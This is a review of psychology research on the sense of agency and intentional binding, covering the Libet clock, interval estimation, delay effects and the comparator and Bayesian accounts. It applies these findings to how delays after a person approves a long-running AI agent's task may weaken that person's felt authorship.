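# Delay between a person's approval and the outcomes of long-running AI agents: effects on felt authorship

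## What is the sense of agency, and which delays does a long-running agent add?

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own acts and, through them, events in the world. People usually have this experience without noticing it, as when they press a light switch and see the room brighten. Psychologists and neuroscientists study how it arises and why it sometimes misleads people, and have studied its disturbance in schizophrenia more than in any other illness. In their standard experiment, a person presses a key and a tone sounds a fraction of a second later.

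A long-running agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps over minutes or hours without a person directing each step. The person's only part may be an approval, the act of authorizing a task, a plan or a single step, and the agent does the rest while the person is at dinner or asleep. Felt authorship is the sense that an outcome is one's own doing, whether the person feels it at once or judges it afterwards. People feel that they caused an outcome most readily when it immediately follows their own act, so there is reason to expect that a long delay after approval weakens felt authorship. It is harder to say how much, or whether messages during or after the run can restore it, because the evidence comes almost entirely from far shorter delays.

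### Feeling, judgment, control and responsibility

The sense of agency has two levels, a distinction that Synofzik and others first drew in 2008 and that Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013) restate in *The experience of agency*. The feeling of agency is an immediate, unreflective and automatic registration of whether one is the agent. The judgment of agency is a belief about who did something. In experiments, researchers usually measure it by asking people to consider whether they caused something and answer on a rating scale.

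The feeling of agency and the judgment of agency draw on different information. Synofzik and colleagues propose that the feeling depends largely on how the brain controls movement. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it keeps a copy, uses it to predict what the person should sense next, and can compare that prediction with what they actually sense. The judgment combines the feeling with background beliefs, the setting and social norms. The brain weights each cue by its reliability, so a cue that comes after the action, such as its visible result, counts for more when the prediction is weak.

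*What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) describes the feeling of agency as a "background buzz of control" and gives a case where it differs from the judgment of agency. A person alone in a room does something, and an unexpected outcome follows. The surprise weakens the feeling of agency, but because nobody else is there, the person concludes that they must have caused the outcome. A user who learns what an agent did overnight may be in a similar position, with little or no feeling of agency but plenty of grounds for a judgment.

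Neither level is the same as actual control. Moore describes how the sociologist James Henslin joined dice games among St. Louis cab drivers in the 1960s. The drivers threw harder when they needed a high number and more gently when they needed a low one, although the force of a throw doesn't control the result. Many buttons at pedestrian crossings also do nothing, because a timer changes the lights, and most people who press them never notice. People can also feel no control over actions they do control. Moore quotes the case of a patient with schizophrenia who picked up a pen and reported that he did not control his fingers.

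Moral and legal responsibility is distinct from the sense of agency, because other people have a say in it and can weigh what a person knew, intended and could have prevented. Moore cites an argument by Patrick Haggard and Manos Tsakiris that the sense of agency plays a key role in guiding how people attribute responsibility. But a manager may feel no authorship over a letter that went out under her name and still be answerable for it. Evidence that delay weakens felt authorship would therefore not show that delay makes anyone less responsible, though it might help to explain why a person feels less responsible.

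### Intentional binding and its two measures

Researchers can measure the sense of agency by asking people about it, but Moore points out two difficulties. People are only faintly aware of the experience while they act, and direct questions are open to demand effects, in which participants give the answer they think the experimenter wants. Researchers therefore also use implicit measures, recording something that accompanies voluntary action and inferring the sense of agency from it. The most widely used is intentional binding, or temporal binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary act and its outcome as closer in time than they were.

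Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, named the effect and measured it with a method most psychologists now call the Libet clock. Wilhelm Wundt devised the method in the nineteenth century to study attention, and Benjamin Libet used it in the 1980s to time people's awareness of their own intentions. The participant watches a hand sweep round a dial on a screen, once every 2,560 ms in the 2002 experiment, and presses a key at a moment they choose. In some blocks of trials, the press produces a tone 250 ms later. After the hand stops, the participant reports where it was at the press or, in separate blocks, at the tone.

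Because the hand moves at a constant speed, a position on the dial converts into a time. *Decoding time from space* (Han, Steinborn and Cao, 2026), a review of the method, gives the example of a participant who presses at the 30-minute mark but reports the 40-minute mark. The error is one sixth of a turn, or about 427 ms at 2,560 ms per turn. The same report would also fit an error of one and one-sixth turns, so the conversion assumes that nobody errs by more than half a turn. The largest error the method can measure is therefore 1,280 ms.

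Such reports are off for reasons that have nothing to do with agency. They vary with attention, for instance, and people tend to remember a moving object as further along its path than it was. Experimenters deal with this by timing each event twice, once when it occurs alone (the baseline condition) and once when press and tone occur as a pair (the operant condition). The judgment error is the reported time minus the actual time, so a positive error means that the participant placed the event too late. The shift is then a simple difference:

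shift = judgment error when paired − judgment error when alone

The averages that Haggard and colleagues obtained from nine participants work out as follows.

| Event | Error when alone | Error when paired | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key press | +6 ms | +21 ms | 21 − 6 = +15 ms |
| Tone | +15 ms | −31 ms | −31 − 15 = −46 ms |

The reported time of the press moved 15 ms later and that of the tone moved 46 ms earlier, which brought the two events 61 ms closer together. The intervals give the same result. The baseline errors alone would make the true gap of 250 ms look like 259 ms (250 + 15 − 6), whereas the paired reports put it at 198 ms (250 − 31 − 21). Some researchers report the sum of the two shifts as total binding, as in *The relationship between interoception and agency and its modulation by heartbeats*.

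One of the dial's 60 marks corresponds to about 43 ms, so the reported time of the tone shifted by roughly one mark and that of the press by a third of one. A single trial can't reveal shifts this small, so they appear only in averages, here over blocks of 40 trials.

To test whether the shifts were specific to voluntary action, Haggard and colleagues also made participants' hands twitch with a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex and again played a tone 250 ms later. The shifts reversed, with participants placing the twitch 27 ms earlier and the tone 31 ms later than in the baselines, so the two events seemed further apart. With a sham pulse, which clicked without moving the hand, the shifts were only 7 and 8 ms. The idea that binding marks agency rests on this contrast between voluntary and involuntary movement, but Synofzik and colleagues, among others, doubt it because binding may track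 perceived causation in general.

The second measure, interval estimation, does not use the clock. Participants state how many milliseconds they think passed between act and outcome. Moore and Obhi (2012) report in *Intentional Binding and the Sense of Agency* that several researchers turned to this measure because of criticisms of the clock, and that its results agree with the clock's, with people giving shorter estimates after voluntary movements than after passive ones. In *The Senses of Agency and Ownership in Patients With Borderline Personality Disorder*, for example, participants pressed a button, heard a sound 100, 400 or 700 ms later and said their estimate aloud. They had learned beforehand that the delay could be anything up to 1,000 ms.

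*Attribution of Intentional Causation Influences the Perception of Observed Movements* also found a small difference. People in a brain scanner watched movements made by somebody else and estimated the interval between each movement and what followed. Their estimates averaged 542 ms when they took the movement to be an intentional cause of what followed, and 560 ms when they did not. Unlike the clock method, a single interval estimate doesn't show whether the perceived time of the act or of the outcome has shifted.

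Neither measure includes the question "did you cause that?", and answers to such questions need not agree with binding. In *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency* (Moore, Middleton and colleagues, 2012), 20 people pressed a key that produced a tone after 250 ms on a random half of 300 trials. After each press, they reported the clock time of the press and then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they expected a tone on the next trial. Binding grew stronger after a run of presses that had produced tones, but the ratings tended to fall as such a run lengthened, as in the gambler's fallacy. This is modest evidence, because the ratings showed no steady linear trend and expecting the next tone is not quite the same as judging that one caused the last. Moore and colleagues concluded that the implicit and explicit levels are separable but unlikely to be fully independent.

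### Three delays in a delegated task

An invented example shows the delays that can occur when an agent does the work. At 18:00, a shop owner reads and approves an agent's plan to update the prices in an online shop. The agent changes the prices at 21:30, customers place orders at a wrong price at 23:00, and the owner reads about it at 08:00 the next morning.

| Delay | Runs from | Runs to | In the invented example |
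|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-to-action delay | the person's approval | the agent's act | 18:00 to 21:30, 3.5 hours |
| Action-to-outcome delay | the act | its effect | 21:30 to 23:00, 1.5 hours |
| Outcome-to-notice delay | the effect | the moment the person learns of it | 23:00 to 08:00, 9 hours |

The owner's position differs in each period. Until 21:30 nothing in the shop has changed and the owner can still withdraw the approval, but a supplier may change a cost that the plan assumed. Between 21:30 and 23:00 the site shows the wrong price, but nobody has ordered at that price, so a correction would be cheap. After 23:00 the losses grow, and the owner does nothing because they don't know about them.

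The delays can also change independently. An alert at 23:01 would cut the last delay to a minute and leave the first two unchanged. If the agent sends that alert while it is still working, it is a check-in, meaning a message during a run that informs the person or asks for a decision. At 08:00 the owner reads an outcome report, which is given after a run and describes what the agent did and what came of it.

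When the orders arrive, the owner has no feeling of agency over them because the owner does not yet know about them. The owner can form a judgment of agency only at 08:00, and that judgment may well depend on whether the wrong figure was already in the plan or the agent introduced it while carrying the plan out. The owner had actual control for as long as the approval could be withdrawn, and in principle for some time afterwards. The owner is also responsible to the customers, who bought from the shop and will bring their complaints to its owner whatever the owner feels.

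The standard laboratory task contains only one of the three delays, the one between action and outcome. Participants perform the action themselves, so no time passes between authorizing and acting, and they hear the tone as it sounds, so no time passes between outcome and notice. Even the action-to-outcome delay matches only loosely, because the agent, not the shop owner, performs the act at 21:30. A closer counterpart to the laboratory interval is the time from the person's own voluntary act to the moment they perceive its effect, which for the shop owner is the whole 14 hours.

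Most binding experiments use delays under a second. Haggard and colleagues went up to 650 ms in their second experiment, and the shift in the tone's perceived time shrank as the delay grew. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* used delays of 0, 250 and 500 ms in its online experiment with 76 participants. In *Examining the effect of Libet clock stimulus parameters on temporal binding*, the tone followed the press by 250 ms. Fourteen hours is about 200,000 times as long as 250 ms, and the shortest of the owner's three delays, the hour and a half before the orders came in, is more than 20,000 times as long.

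One part of the owner's evening falls within the range of delays tested in the laboratory. If the screen confirmed the approval a moment after the click at 18:00, the click was a voluntary act with a prompt effect, and the owner may well have felt in control of that exchange. The orders at 23:00 came five hours later, far outside that range.

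## Does intentional binding weaken as the outcome is delayed?

In experiments that use the Libet clock, intentional binding usually weakens as the delay between action and outcome grows from a quarter of a second to about two thirds of a second. Several experiments that used other methods found the opposite, or found binding at some delays and none at others. People's ratings of how much they caused the outcome fall more consistently as the delay grows. Nearly all of this evidence comes from delays under one second, and only a few experiments used delays of two seconds or more.

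### The Libet clock between 250 and 650 ms

In the second experiment of Haggard and colleagues' 2002 paper, twelve new participants pressed a key and heard a tone 250, 450 or 650 ms later. They reported only when the tone sounded, so the results cover the outcome's shift toward the act (outcome binding) but not the act's shift toward the outcome (action binding). The delay stayed the same within each block in half of the experiment and changed unpredictably from trial to trial in the other half. Each half had its own baseline block, in which tones sounded without any press.

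| Delay | Shift of the tone, constant delay | Shift of the tone, varying delay |
|---|---|---|
| 250 ms | −97 ms | −32 ms |
| 450 ms | −35 ms | +4 ms |
| 650 ms | −11 ms | +16 ms |

A negative number means participants placed the tone earlier than when it played on its own, and so closer to the press. With a constant delay, the shift at 650 ms was about a ninth of the shift at 250 ms. With a varying delay, participants placed the tone closer to the press only at 250 ms, and at 650 ms they placed it slightly farther away. Haggard and colleagues concluded that binding depends on how close together the two events are and how well people can predict the timing.

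They also used the result to argue against an explanation based on attention. People tend to perceive an event as earlier when they are attending to it, so the tone might seem early because attention has moved to it from the press. If so, a longer gap should have produced a larger shift, because attention takes time to move, but the shift shrank as the gap grew.

Because this experiment had only 12 participants, the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. In the first experiment, a constant delay of 250 ms produced a shift of −46 ms, less than half the −97 ms found here. The rate of decline is just as uncertain. If the shift kept shrinking as it did between 450 and 650 ms, it would reach zero at about 740 ms, but other experiments have found binding at much longer delays.

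A larger experiment with the same clock found a slower decline. In *Acting and Reacting*, Ruess, Thomaschke and Kiesel analyzed data from 76 people who pressed one of two keys and heard a tone after either 250 or 600 ms. The perceived time of the tone shifted toward the press by an average of 58 ms at the short delay and 42 ms at the long one. More than two thirds of the binding therefore remained at 600 ms, whereas the 2002 figures would suggest that very little did.

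Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency*, pooled 75 published studies of action binding and outcome binding in a meta-analysis. Outcome binding was large and action binding was modest. Both depended on how voluntary the action was, which was the only factor reported for action binding. The size of outcome binding also depended on the delay, on which sense received the outcome and on whether the outcome was pleasant or unpleasant. The effect of delay alone doesn't establish whether outcome binding weakens or strengthens as the delay grows.

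An earlier meta-analysis by Tanaka and others, covering 78 studies, suggests why delay might affect one component but not the other. As *Influence of arousal on intentional binding* summarizes it, action binding depends more on whether people can control the outcome's timing, and outcome binding more on whether they can predict it. With a longer delay, participants keep the same control, since the key still produces the tone, but the tone's timing is harder to predict because people time long intervals less precisely than short ones.

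Zhao and colleagues also found less direct neuroimaging evidence for the same conclusion. They combined 48 brain-imaging studies of agency and linked the temporoparietal junction, a region involved in integrating events over a delay, only to outcome binding. None of the 48 studies measured binding, so the link rests on matching brain regions to the factors that affect binding in the behavioral studies.

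If delay mainly affects the binding of the outcome, the binding of the press should change little. In the first 2002 experiment, the press accounted for 15 of the 61 ms of total binding, or about a quarter.

### Binding that grows with delay, or fails to appear

Results from other measures differ from the clock results and from one another. In *Magnitude estimation reveals temporal binding at super-second intervals*, Humphreys and Buehner (2009) asked people to estimate the interval's length as a number, and found reliable binding at intervals far longer than any tested before. According to Silver, Tatler and colleagues in *Method matters*, this effect also grew as the interval increased from 0 to 2,000 ms. These findings are inconsistent with a decline that ends before one second.

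Part of the conflict may come from the units. If people perceived every interval they cause as a tenth shorter than it was, the compression would be 20 ms at a delay of 200 ms and 200 ms at a delay of 2,000 ms. Binding would grow tenfold in milliseconds but stay the same as a proportion of the delay. The choice of units can't explain the clock results, though, because the shift shrank in milliseconds and so shrank even faster as a proportion.

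The same disagreement appears below one second. *Explicit and implicit sense of agency in depersonalisation experiences* (Ciaunica, Ayache and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 93 people. Participants pressed the space bar when a dot turned green, heard a tone 100, 300, 500, 700 or 900 ms later and marked their estimate of the interval on a scale from 0 to 1,000 ms. In the baseline, they estimated the interval between two tones. Estimates were reliably shorter after a press than in the baseline at 500, 700 and 900 ms, but not at 100 or 300 ms. Based on the clock results, one would expect the strongest binding at those short delays. About half of the participants had frequent experiences of depersonalisation, a feeling of detachment from oneself and one's body, but the two halves did not differ significantly in implicit agency overall.

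Silver and colleagues tested whether the method of measuring intervals could be responsible. They ran the study online with seven delays, from 200 to 2,600 ms in 400 ms steps. Some participants typed an estimate in milliseconds, and others reproduced the interval by pressing the space bar twice. Within each group, some caused the event themselves and others only watched an on-screen hand press a button.

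The two methods gave opposite trends up to 1,400 ms. People who replicated the interval made the shortest one much too long, and their replications shrank relative to the true interval as the delay grew, so a researcher using only this method would have reported that compression increased steadily with delay. People who typed a number showed less and less compression up to 1,400 ms. Their values were too short at 200 and 600 ms, too long from 1,400 to 1,800 ms, and too short again at 2,600 ms.

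Binding is the difference between how long people judge intervals they cause and intervals they only observe, so neither trend measures it alone. Where the two judgments differed reliably, people judged the intervals they caused as longer, which is the opposite of binding. This happened at 1,000, 1,400 and 1,800 ms with typed estimates and at 200 ms with replication. Silver and colleagues attribute the result to their control condition. The hand on the screen pressed its button in a single frame, so the start of the interval was clear, whereas a person pressing a real key may feel that the interval began with the decision to press or the first movement of the finger. That would make the interval seem longer and could hide any compression.

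Exclusions also cut the sample from 210 people to 136, and the group that caused the event and typed estimates fell from 47 to 26. Despite these problems, the experiment still shows that the method of measurement changes how interval judgments vary with delay, because all the groups saw the same seven delays. But it cannot show whether binding itself is present at delays of one or two seconds.

In one virtual reality study, binding appeared only at the shortest delay, and only when the avatar's hands moved with the participant's. In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (Mariano, Stanco and colleagues, 2026), people wearing a headset pressed a button to switch on a virtual light bulb, or an experimenter pressed their finger onto the button. The bulb lit up 200, 400 or 600 ms later. In the first experiment, the avatar's hands stayed still, and the 35 participants showed no binding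 at any delay. In the second, with 35 other people, the avatar's hands moved with the real ones, and binding appeared at 200 ms but not at 400 or 600 ms.

The second result agrees in direction with the Libet clock results, although binding disappeared at a shorter delay than it did for Ruess and colleagues. The first is harder to interpret. The two experiments tested different people, who weren't randomly assigned, so the comparison between them is weaker. Still, it suggests that the timing of the outcome isn't enough to produce binding when people lack the usual signs that the movement was theirs. In both experiments, participants gave themselves higher ratings when they had pressed the button than when the experimenter had pressed their finger, so they knew what they had done even where binding was missing.

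### What people answer when asked

Delay has a clearer effect when experimenters ask people whether they caused an outcome. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how people interact with artificial agents, cites a series of studies in which the sense of agency declined gradually as the delay grew. Wen, Yamashita and Asama reported in 2015 that ratings were high at delays below about 300 ms and fell as the delay approached one second.

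Ruess and colleagues measured both binding and felt influence in the same people, so the two can be compared. In a separate part of each session, participants rated their influence on the tone from 0 to 100%. The average rating fell from 78% at a 250 ms delay to 61% at 600 ms, although participants' actual control was the same, since the key produced the tone on every trial at both delays. Most participants still rated their influence as more than medium at the longer delay. Delay accounted for about half of the variance in ratings that other factors left unexplained, compared with 8% of the corresponding variance in binding.

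Binding and ratings both fell on average, but participants with stronger binding did not reliably give higher ratings, so binding may not measure agency at all.

In the online experiment by Ciaunica and colleagues, participants rated their agency on a nine-point scale after each press. Ratings were about 1.4 points lower at 900 ms than at 100 ms, whereas binding appeared only at the longer delays. The decline in ratings varied between people. Among those with few experiences of depersonalisation, only the difference between 100 and 900 ms was statistically reliable.

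In another experiment, reported in *The Sense of Agency Is More Sensitive to Manipulations of Outcome*, David, Skoruppa and colleagues (2016) fitted 15 people with a glove that tracked their finger movements. A virtual hand on a screen, in line with their own hidden hand, copied those movements. After a signal, participants tapped once with the index finger, which produced a click or, in a second run, changed the color of a virtual button. On each trial, the experimenters delayed either the virtual hand's movement or the outcome by 0, 100, 200, 300, 400 or 600 ms. Participants then said whether it had been them or another person.

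The share of "it was me" answers fell as either delay grew, and it fell faster when the outcome was delayed than when the hand was. Whether the outcome was a sound or a color made no significant difference. David and colleagues had predicted that delaying the hand would have the larger effect, because Metcalfe and others had found that disturbing a cursor's movement reduced people's sense of control more than disturbing its effect on a target. Metcalfe's group had distorted the cursor's path or made a target fail to pop, whereas David's group changed only the timing. David and colleagues suggest that people are especially sensitive to the timing of outcomes because knowing who caused an outcome matters more than knowing who moved a hand.

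The instructions make it harder to read these answers as reports of felt authorship. Participants learned beforehand that another person was doing the same task outside the cabin and that some of the movements might be that person's. The experimenters also told them to check whether the end of their own movement coincided with the click. A participant who noticed a gap therefore had a reason to answer "another person", regardless of how the tap had felt. The experiment shows that people can detect small delays in outcomes and treat them as evidence about who acted. It is weaker evidence about people who don't suspect that someone else acted and aren't looking for a gap.

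### Delays that people have learned to expect

Users of long-running agents usually know that the work will take a while, so it matters whether an expected delay weakens binding less than a surprising one. At the scale of milliseconds, the evidence is mixed and gives little reason to think that expecting a delay restores binding.

Haggard and colleagues found stronger binding when the delay was constant, and therefore predictable, than when it varied. Ruess and colleagues tried to separate the length of the delay from its predictability. For each participant, one key produced the tone after 250 ms in 80% of presses and after 600 ms in the rest, and the other key did the reverse. Binding was much the same whether the tone came at the usual or unusual time for that key. Predictability made a small difference to the ratings at 250 ms and no detectable difference at 600 ms.

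To check that the tone's timing was useful to participants, a further part of the experiment had them react to the tone as fast as they could. They were 132 ms faster at the short delay and 158 ms faster at the long one when they had pressed the key first than when the tone came without a press. The benefit of expecting the tone grew with delay while binding and ratings shrank, which is evidence that binding isn't simply a by-product of expecting the outcome.

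In the conference talk *Temporal Expectations Shape Binding*, Gutzeit varied the delay people were used to between a press and a tone. One group usually heard the tone after about 200 ms and occasionally after about 550 ms. The other group usually heard it after about 550 ms and occasionally after about 200 ms. People used to the short delay showed binding at both delays, and more at 550 ms. Those used to the long delay showed much less binding or none, even on the occasional short-delay trials.

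These results suggest that habit can change how binding varies with delay, and that getting used to longer waits weakened binding overall. The summary of the talk gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the shifts. Ruess and colleagues may have missed such an effect because each of their participants met both delays about equally often over the whole session, so nobody got used to mostly short or mostly long delays. No participants in these experiments were told why the tone was late, and people may well respond differently to a delay when they know the reason for it.

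### The comparator model

Researchers have proposed two families of explanation for the effect of delay. The comparator model, which Haggard (2026) describes in *Sense of Agency*, is based on the control of movement. The brain sends a copy of the motor command, called the efference copy, to an internal model that predicts what should follow. Moore and Obhi distinguish the part that predicts how the body will move from the part that predicts what the person will sense as a result. The comparator then subtracts the actual sensory signals from the prediction. If nothing is left over, the person experiences the event as their own doing. Any remainder, called the prediction error, weakens that experience.

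A delay produces an error because the internal model predicts when an outcome will occur. If the model has learned that a tone follows a press by 250 ms, and the tone comes at 650 ms instead, the expected tone is missing at 250 ms and an unexpected one arrives at 650 ms. A tone at 300 ms would create a smaller mismatch, since the prediction is never exact to the millisecond. This theory therefore accounts well for a gradual fall in ratings over the first few hundred milliseconds. It also fits research showing that people feel their own touch more intensely when it comes with a delay after their movement. On this theory, the delayed touch no longer matches the prediction, so the brain does not dampen it.

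The model doesn't easily explain some of the other findings. Haggard points out that a perfect match produces an output of zero, and it's unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience of having done something. Someone who bakes a soufflé enjoys the taste as the result of their own work, even when they predicted it correctly.

What happens after an act can also change how people perceive the act. Moore and Obhi describe an experiment in which a key press produced a tone on either 75% or 50% of trials. When the chance was 75%, the perceived time of the press shifted even on trials without a tone, as prediction would explain. When the chance was 50%, it shifted only if the tone sounded. In that case the tone seems to have altered the perceived time of a press that was already over, which prediction alone can't explain.

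Long delays are also a problem for the idea that binding comes from the brain's predictions for movement control. *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency* notes that binding occurs at unpredictable delays of more than a second, well beyond the short window in which these predictions are thought to operate. People also show binding for actions they only watch, when their own brain has sent no motor command and made no copy of one.

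### Bayesian causal inference

The rival account treats the perceived link between act and outcome as a conclusion about causes. A person has felt a press and heard a tone, and the brain has to work out whether both come from the same source, the person's own act, or whether the tone came from somewhere else. Researchers call the former a common cause. Let C stand for a common cause and d for the delay. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a common cause once the delay is known:

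P(C | d) = P(d | C) × P(C) / [P(d | C) × P(C) + P(d | not C) × P(not C)]

The prior, P(C), is the probability assigned to a common cause before the timing is known. The likelihood, P(d | C), is the probability of the delay if the press caused the tone. The divisor adds up the two ways the delay could have arisen, so that the probabilities of a common cause and of separate causes sum to one. The probability of a common cause given the delay is therefore proportional to the likelihood times the prior.

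This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect of delay. A person thinks there is an 80% chance that their key produces the tones in a room. In their experience, a tone caused by such a key comes 200 to 300 ms after the press 30% of the time, 600 to 700 ms after it 5% of the time, and 1,500 to 1,600 ms after it only 0.5% of the time. A tone the key didn't cause is equally likely to come at any point within two seconds, so it has a 5% chance of falling in any given 100 ms interval.

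| Delay | Likelihood if the key caused it | Likelihood if it was a stray tone | Probability that the key caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200–300 ms | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.25 = 0.96 |
| 600–700 ms | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.80 |
| 1,500–1,600 ms | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.004 / 0.014 = 0.29 |

In the middle row, the delay is equally probable under both explanations, so the person's estimate stays at 80%. In the last row, the delay is so unusual for this key that a stray tone becomes the better explanation. This conclusion depends heavily on the prior. If the person is alone in a silent room and 99% sure that nothing else could make a tone, the probability that they caused it is still 0.91 after the same delay of about 1,500 ms. The conclusion also depends on experience, because somebody who has used a slow key for years would assign a high likelihood to a delay of 1,500 ms. Under the Bayesian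 account, delay reduces inferred authorship only to the extent that it is unusual for that kind of act and other causes are plausible.

So far, this explains a judgment about causes but not a shift in perceived time. For that, the account needs a further step. If the brain settles on a common cause, it can use the delay that it expects from such acts to correct its own imprecise measurement. A simple version is a weighted average:

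perceived delay = w × measured delay + (1 − w) × expected delay

The weight on the measurement, w, is between 0 and 1 and is higher when the measurement is more reliable. If w is 0.9, a person who expects 200 ms and measures 550 ms will perceive 515 ms, which is 35 ms too short. A person who expects 550 ms and measures 200 ms will perceive 235 ms, which is 35 ms too long. This matches the direction of the results that Gutzeit reported. People used to 200 ms showed more binding at the longer delay, and those used to 550 ms lost it even at the shorter one. The weighted average doesn't explain why people used to 200 ms also showed binding at 200 ms, unless a lifetime of experience had led them to expect effects even sooner after their acts.

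The two steps have opposite effects on binding as the delay grows. The correction gets larger because the measured delay moves further from the expected one, but a common cause becomes less probable, so the brain has less reason to apply the correction. Binding could therefore rise with delay over one range and fall over another, depending on what participants expect and how precisely they perceive time. This might reconcile the decline on the Libet clock with the growth that Humphreys and Buehner found. This flexibility also makes the account hard to refute, since a researcher who is free to choose the expected delay can fit almost any curve. A fair test would need to measure people's expectations separately, or set them by training as Gutzeit did, and then predict binding from them.

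The Bayesian account better explains the 2002 experiment on involuntary twitches, in which participants perceived the twitch and the tone as further apart in time than they were. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that this repulsion fits causal inference and is hard to explain by whether people intended to move. People whose hand twitches involuntarily have little reason to think the twitch caused the tone, and if the brain infers separate causes, it may perceive the two events as further apart.

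The two accounts may describe parts of the same process. Haggard, whose experiments provided much of the support for the comparator model, now describes the core computation behind the sense of agency as a form of causal inference. The motor system's prediction could then be one cue, very precise for the first few hundred milliseconds, and general knowledge about causes could supply the others.

### What holds below four seconds

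The evidence from direct ratings is fairly firm for delays up to about one second. People give themselves less credit for an outcome when it comes later, even if their action produces it every time, but most of the losses found so far are partial. At a 600 ms delay, participants tested by Ruess and colleagues still rated their influence above the midpoint of the scale. None of these experiments collected ratings at delays between one and four seconds, so it's unknown whether the decline continues, levels off or depends on whether people have another cause in mind.

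Binding is well established at delays around 250 ms. On the Libet clock it weakens as the delay grows to about 650 ms, but that decline doesn't hold across methods. With interval estimation, binding can be stronger at the longer delays, and Humphreys and Buehner's result suggests that it survives for more than a second. Silver and colleagues tried to trace it up to 2,600 ms but did not get a usable comparison between caused and observed events. Fitting a line to the clock results and extending it to four seconds would predict no binding at delays where Humphreys and Buehner found it.

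## Does intentional binding measure felt authorship, and can it be used for hours?

Intentional binding is a poor measure of felt authorship, and neither the Libet clock nor interval estimation can measure binding over delays of hours. In several experiments, people showed as much binding without a voluntary act as with one, and people with stronger binding did not reliably feel more strongly that they had caused the outcome. Voluntary action may still strengthen binding somewhat on average. Nearly all of this evidence comes from delays of about a second or less.

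### Binding without a voluntary act

The voluntary key presses and involuntary twitches in the 2002 experiment differed in predictability as well as intention. People know when they are about to press a key, but a magnetic pulse takes them by surprise, and predictability affects when people perceive an event. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Intentional Binding – Merely a Procedural Confound?* that the difference in binding disappeared when other researchers controlled for predictability.

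The reversed shift after a twitch doesn't require intention either. In the model from *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* (2019), the brain adjusts the interval it senses toward the delay it expects. This can shorten the perceived interval after a movement that the brain registers promptly, and lengthen it after a twitch that the brain registers so late that the sensed interval is shorter than expected.

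In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019) had participants in virtual reality either press a virtual key or watch a prerecorded press that matched a real one in timing and position, and then hear a tone. Watching removed the intention but kept what participants saw and heard. Compared with a condition in which they only observed two events, participants underestimated the interval between press and tone by the same amount whether they pressed the key or watched. Suzuki and colleagues concluded that people perceive events as closer together in time when they take them to be causally related, and that anyone who links binding to agency must show an effect beyond that of perceived causation.

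Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, compared voluntary movements, passive movements and external events such as sounds, all about equally predictable. A sound or visual signal followed each one. Estimates of the interval were shorter after either kind of movement than after the external event, but no shorter after voluntary movements than after passive ones. The study therefore found an effect of movement but no added effect of intention, although a null result can't rule out a small one.

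Gutzeit and colleagues at the University of Würzburg argue that the usual comparison creates much of the effect. In a typical interval experiment, people press a key in one condition and only watch or listen in the other, so the conditions differ in movement, attention and workload as well as in agency. They first ran such an experiment with 40 people, then had 40 others press a key in both conditions.

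The screen showed four small pictures, two of them white and two changing color at random. When participants pressed the key for a white picture, it turned yellow 300, 500 or 700 ms later. When they pressed the key for a flickering picture, its color changed one last time after one of the same delays, which looked like another random change. Participants then held down the space bar for as long as they thought the delay had lasted. On some trials, they also rated how responsible they felt for the final change.

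| Experiment and condition | Average error in the reproduced interval | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1: pressing a key | −149 ms | 74% |
| 1: only watching | −79 ms | 11% |
| 2: pressing for a white picture | −131 ms | 79% |
| 2: pressing for a flickering picture | −143 ms | 26% |

The usual comparison showed 70 ms of binding in the first experiment. The second experiment showed none, although felt responsibility still differed by more than 50 percentage points. Its results were about seven times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one of the size earlier studies found. The researchers added that calculation after seeing the null result.

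One objection is that the key press did trigger the last change of the flickering picture, and participants may have sensed this. Gutzeit and colleagues therefore looked separately at the quarter of participants who had felt least responsible for that change. This group gave average ratings of 90% for the white picture and 5% for the flickering one, and still showed no binding, but it included only ten people. The researchers suggest that people group events that belong together, such as the two events of a single trial, and perceive them as closer in time.

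They caution that these results don't carry over directly to the Libet clock, but the clock has similar problems. They describe an experiment in which Schwarz and Weller briefly changed the color of the clock's hand. The change had no causal connection to the press or the tone, but participants' time reports shifted toward it, and binding reversed when it came before the press or after the tone. Ivanof (2021) found in a doctoral thesis that the clock's speed and radius also affect the size of binding.

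Group averages hide large differences between people. The conference abstract *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?* reports that 15 of 35 people in a pilot study, and 11 of 20 in a public dataset, had an average shift opposite to binding for either the act or the outcome. Random error could produce many of these reversals. If noise reversed the act shift in a quarter of people and, independently, the outcome shift in a quarter, about 44% of people would show at least one reversal. Whether the reversals are noise or real, a researcher couldn't use one person's binding score to tell how much authorship that person felt.

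### Binding and people's own answers

If binding and ratings both measured felt authorship, people with stronger binding should give higher ratings. *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?* (Dewey and Knoblich, 2014) tested this with 78 people. Participants pressed a key, heard a tone 200, 400 or 1,200 ms later and reproduced the interval between the press and the tone. In the comparison condition, they reproduced the interval between two computer-triggered tones. After each block of key presses, they rated from one to nine how confident they were that their presses had produced the tones.

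The correlations between binding and these ratings were 0.17, 0.08 and 0.13 at the three delays, and none was statistically reliable. Even the largest corresponds to less than 3% of shared variance. Noise in the binding scores probably does not fully explain these weak correlations, because the scores at different delays correlated with one another at 0.41 to 0.72. Binding was also unrelated to sensory attenuation, another implicit measure, based on people's tendency to hear tones they cause as quieter.

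However, participants had little reason to doubt that they had caused the tones, and most gave medium to high ratings. Dewey and Knoblich acknowledge that the measures might agree better when it is less clear who caused an outcome, or when researchers use the Libet clock. Ruess and colleagues used the clock and also found no reliable link.

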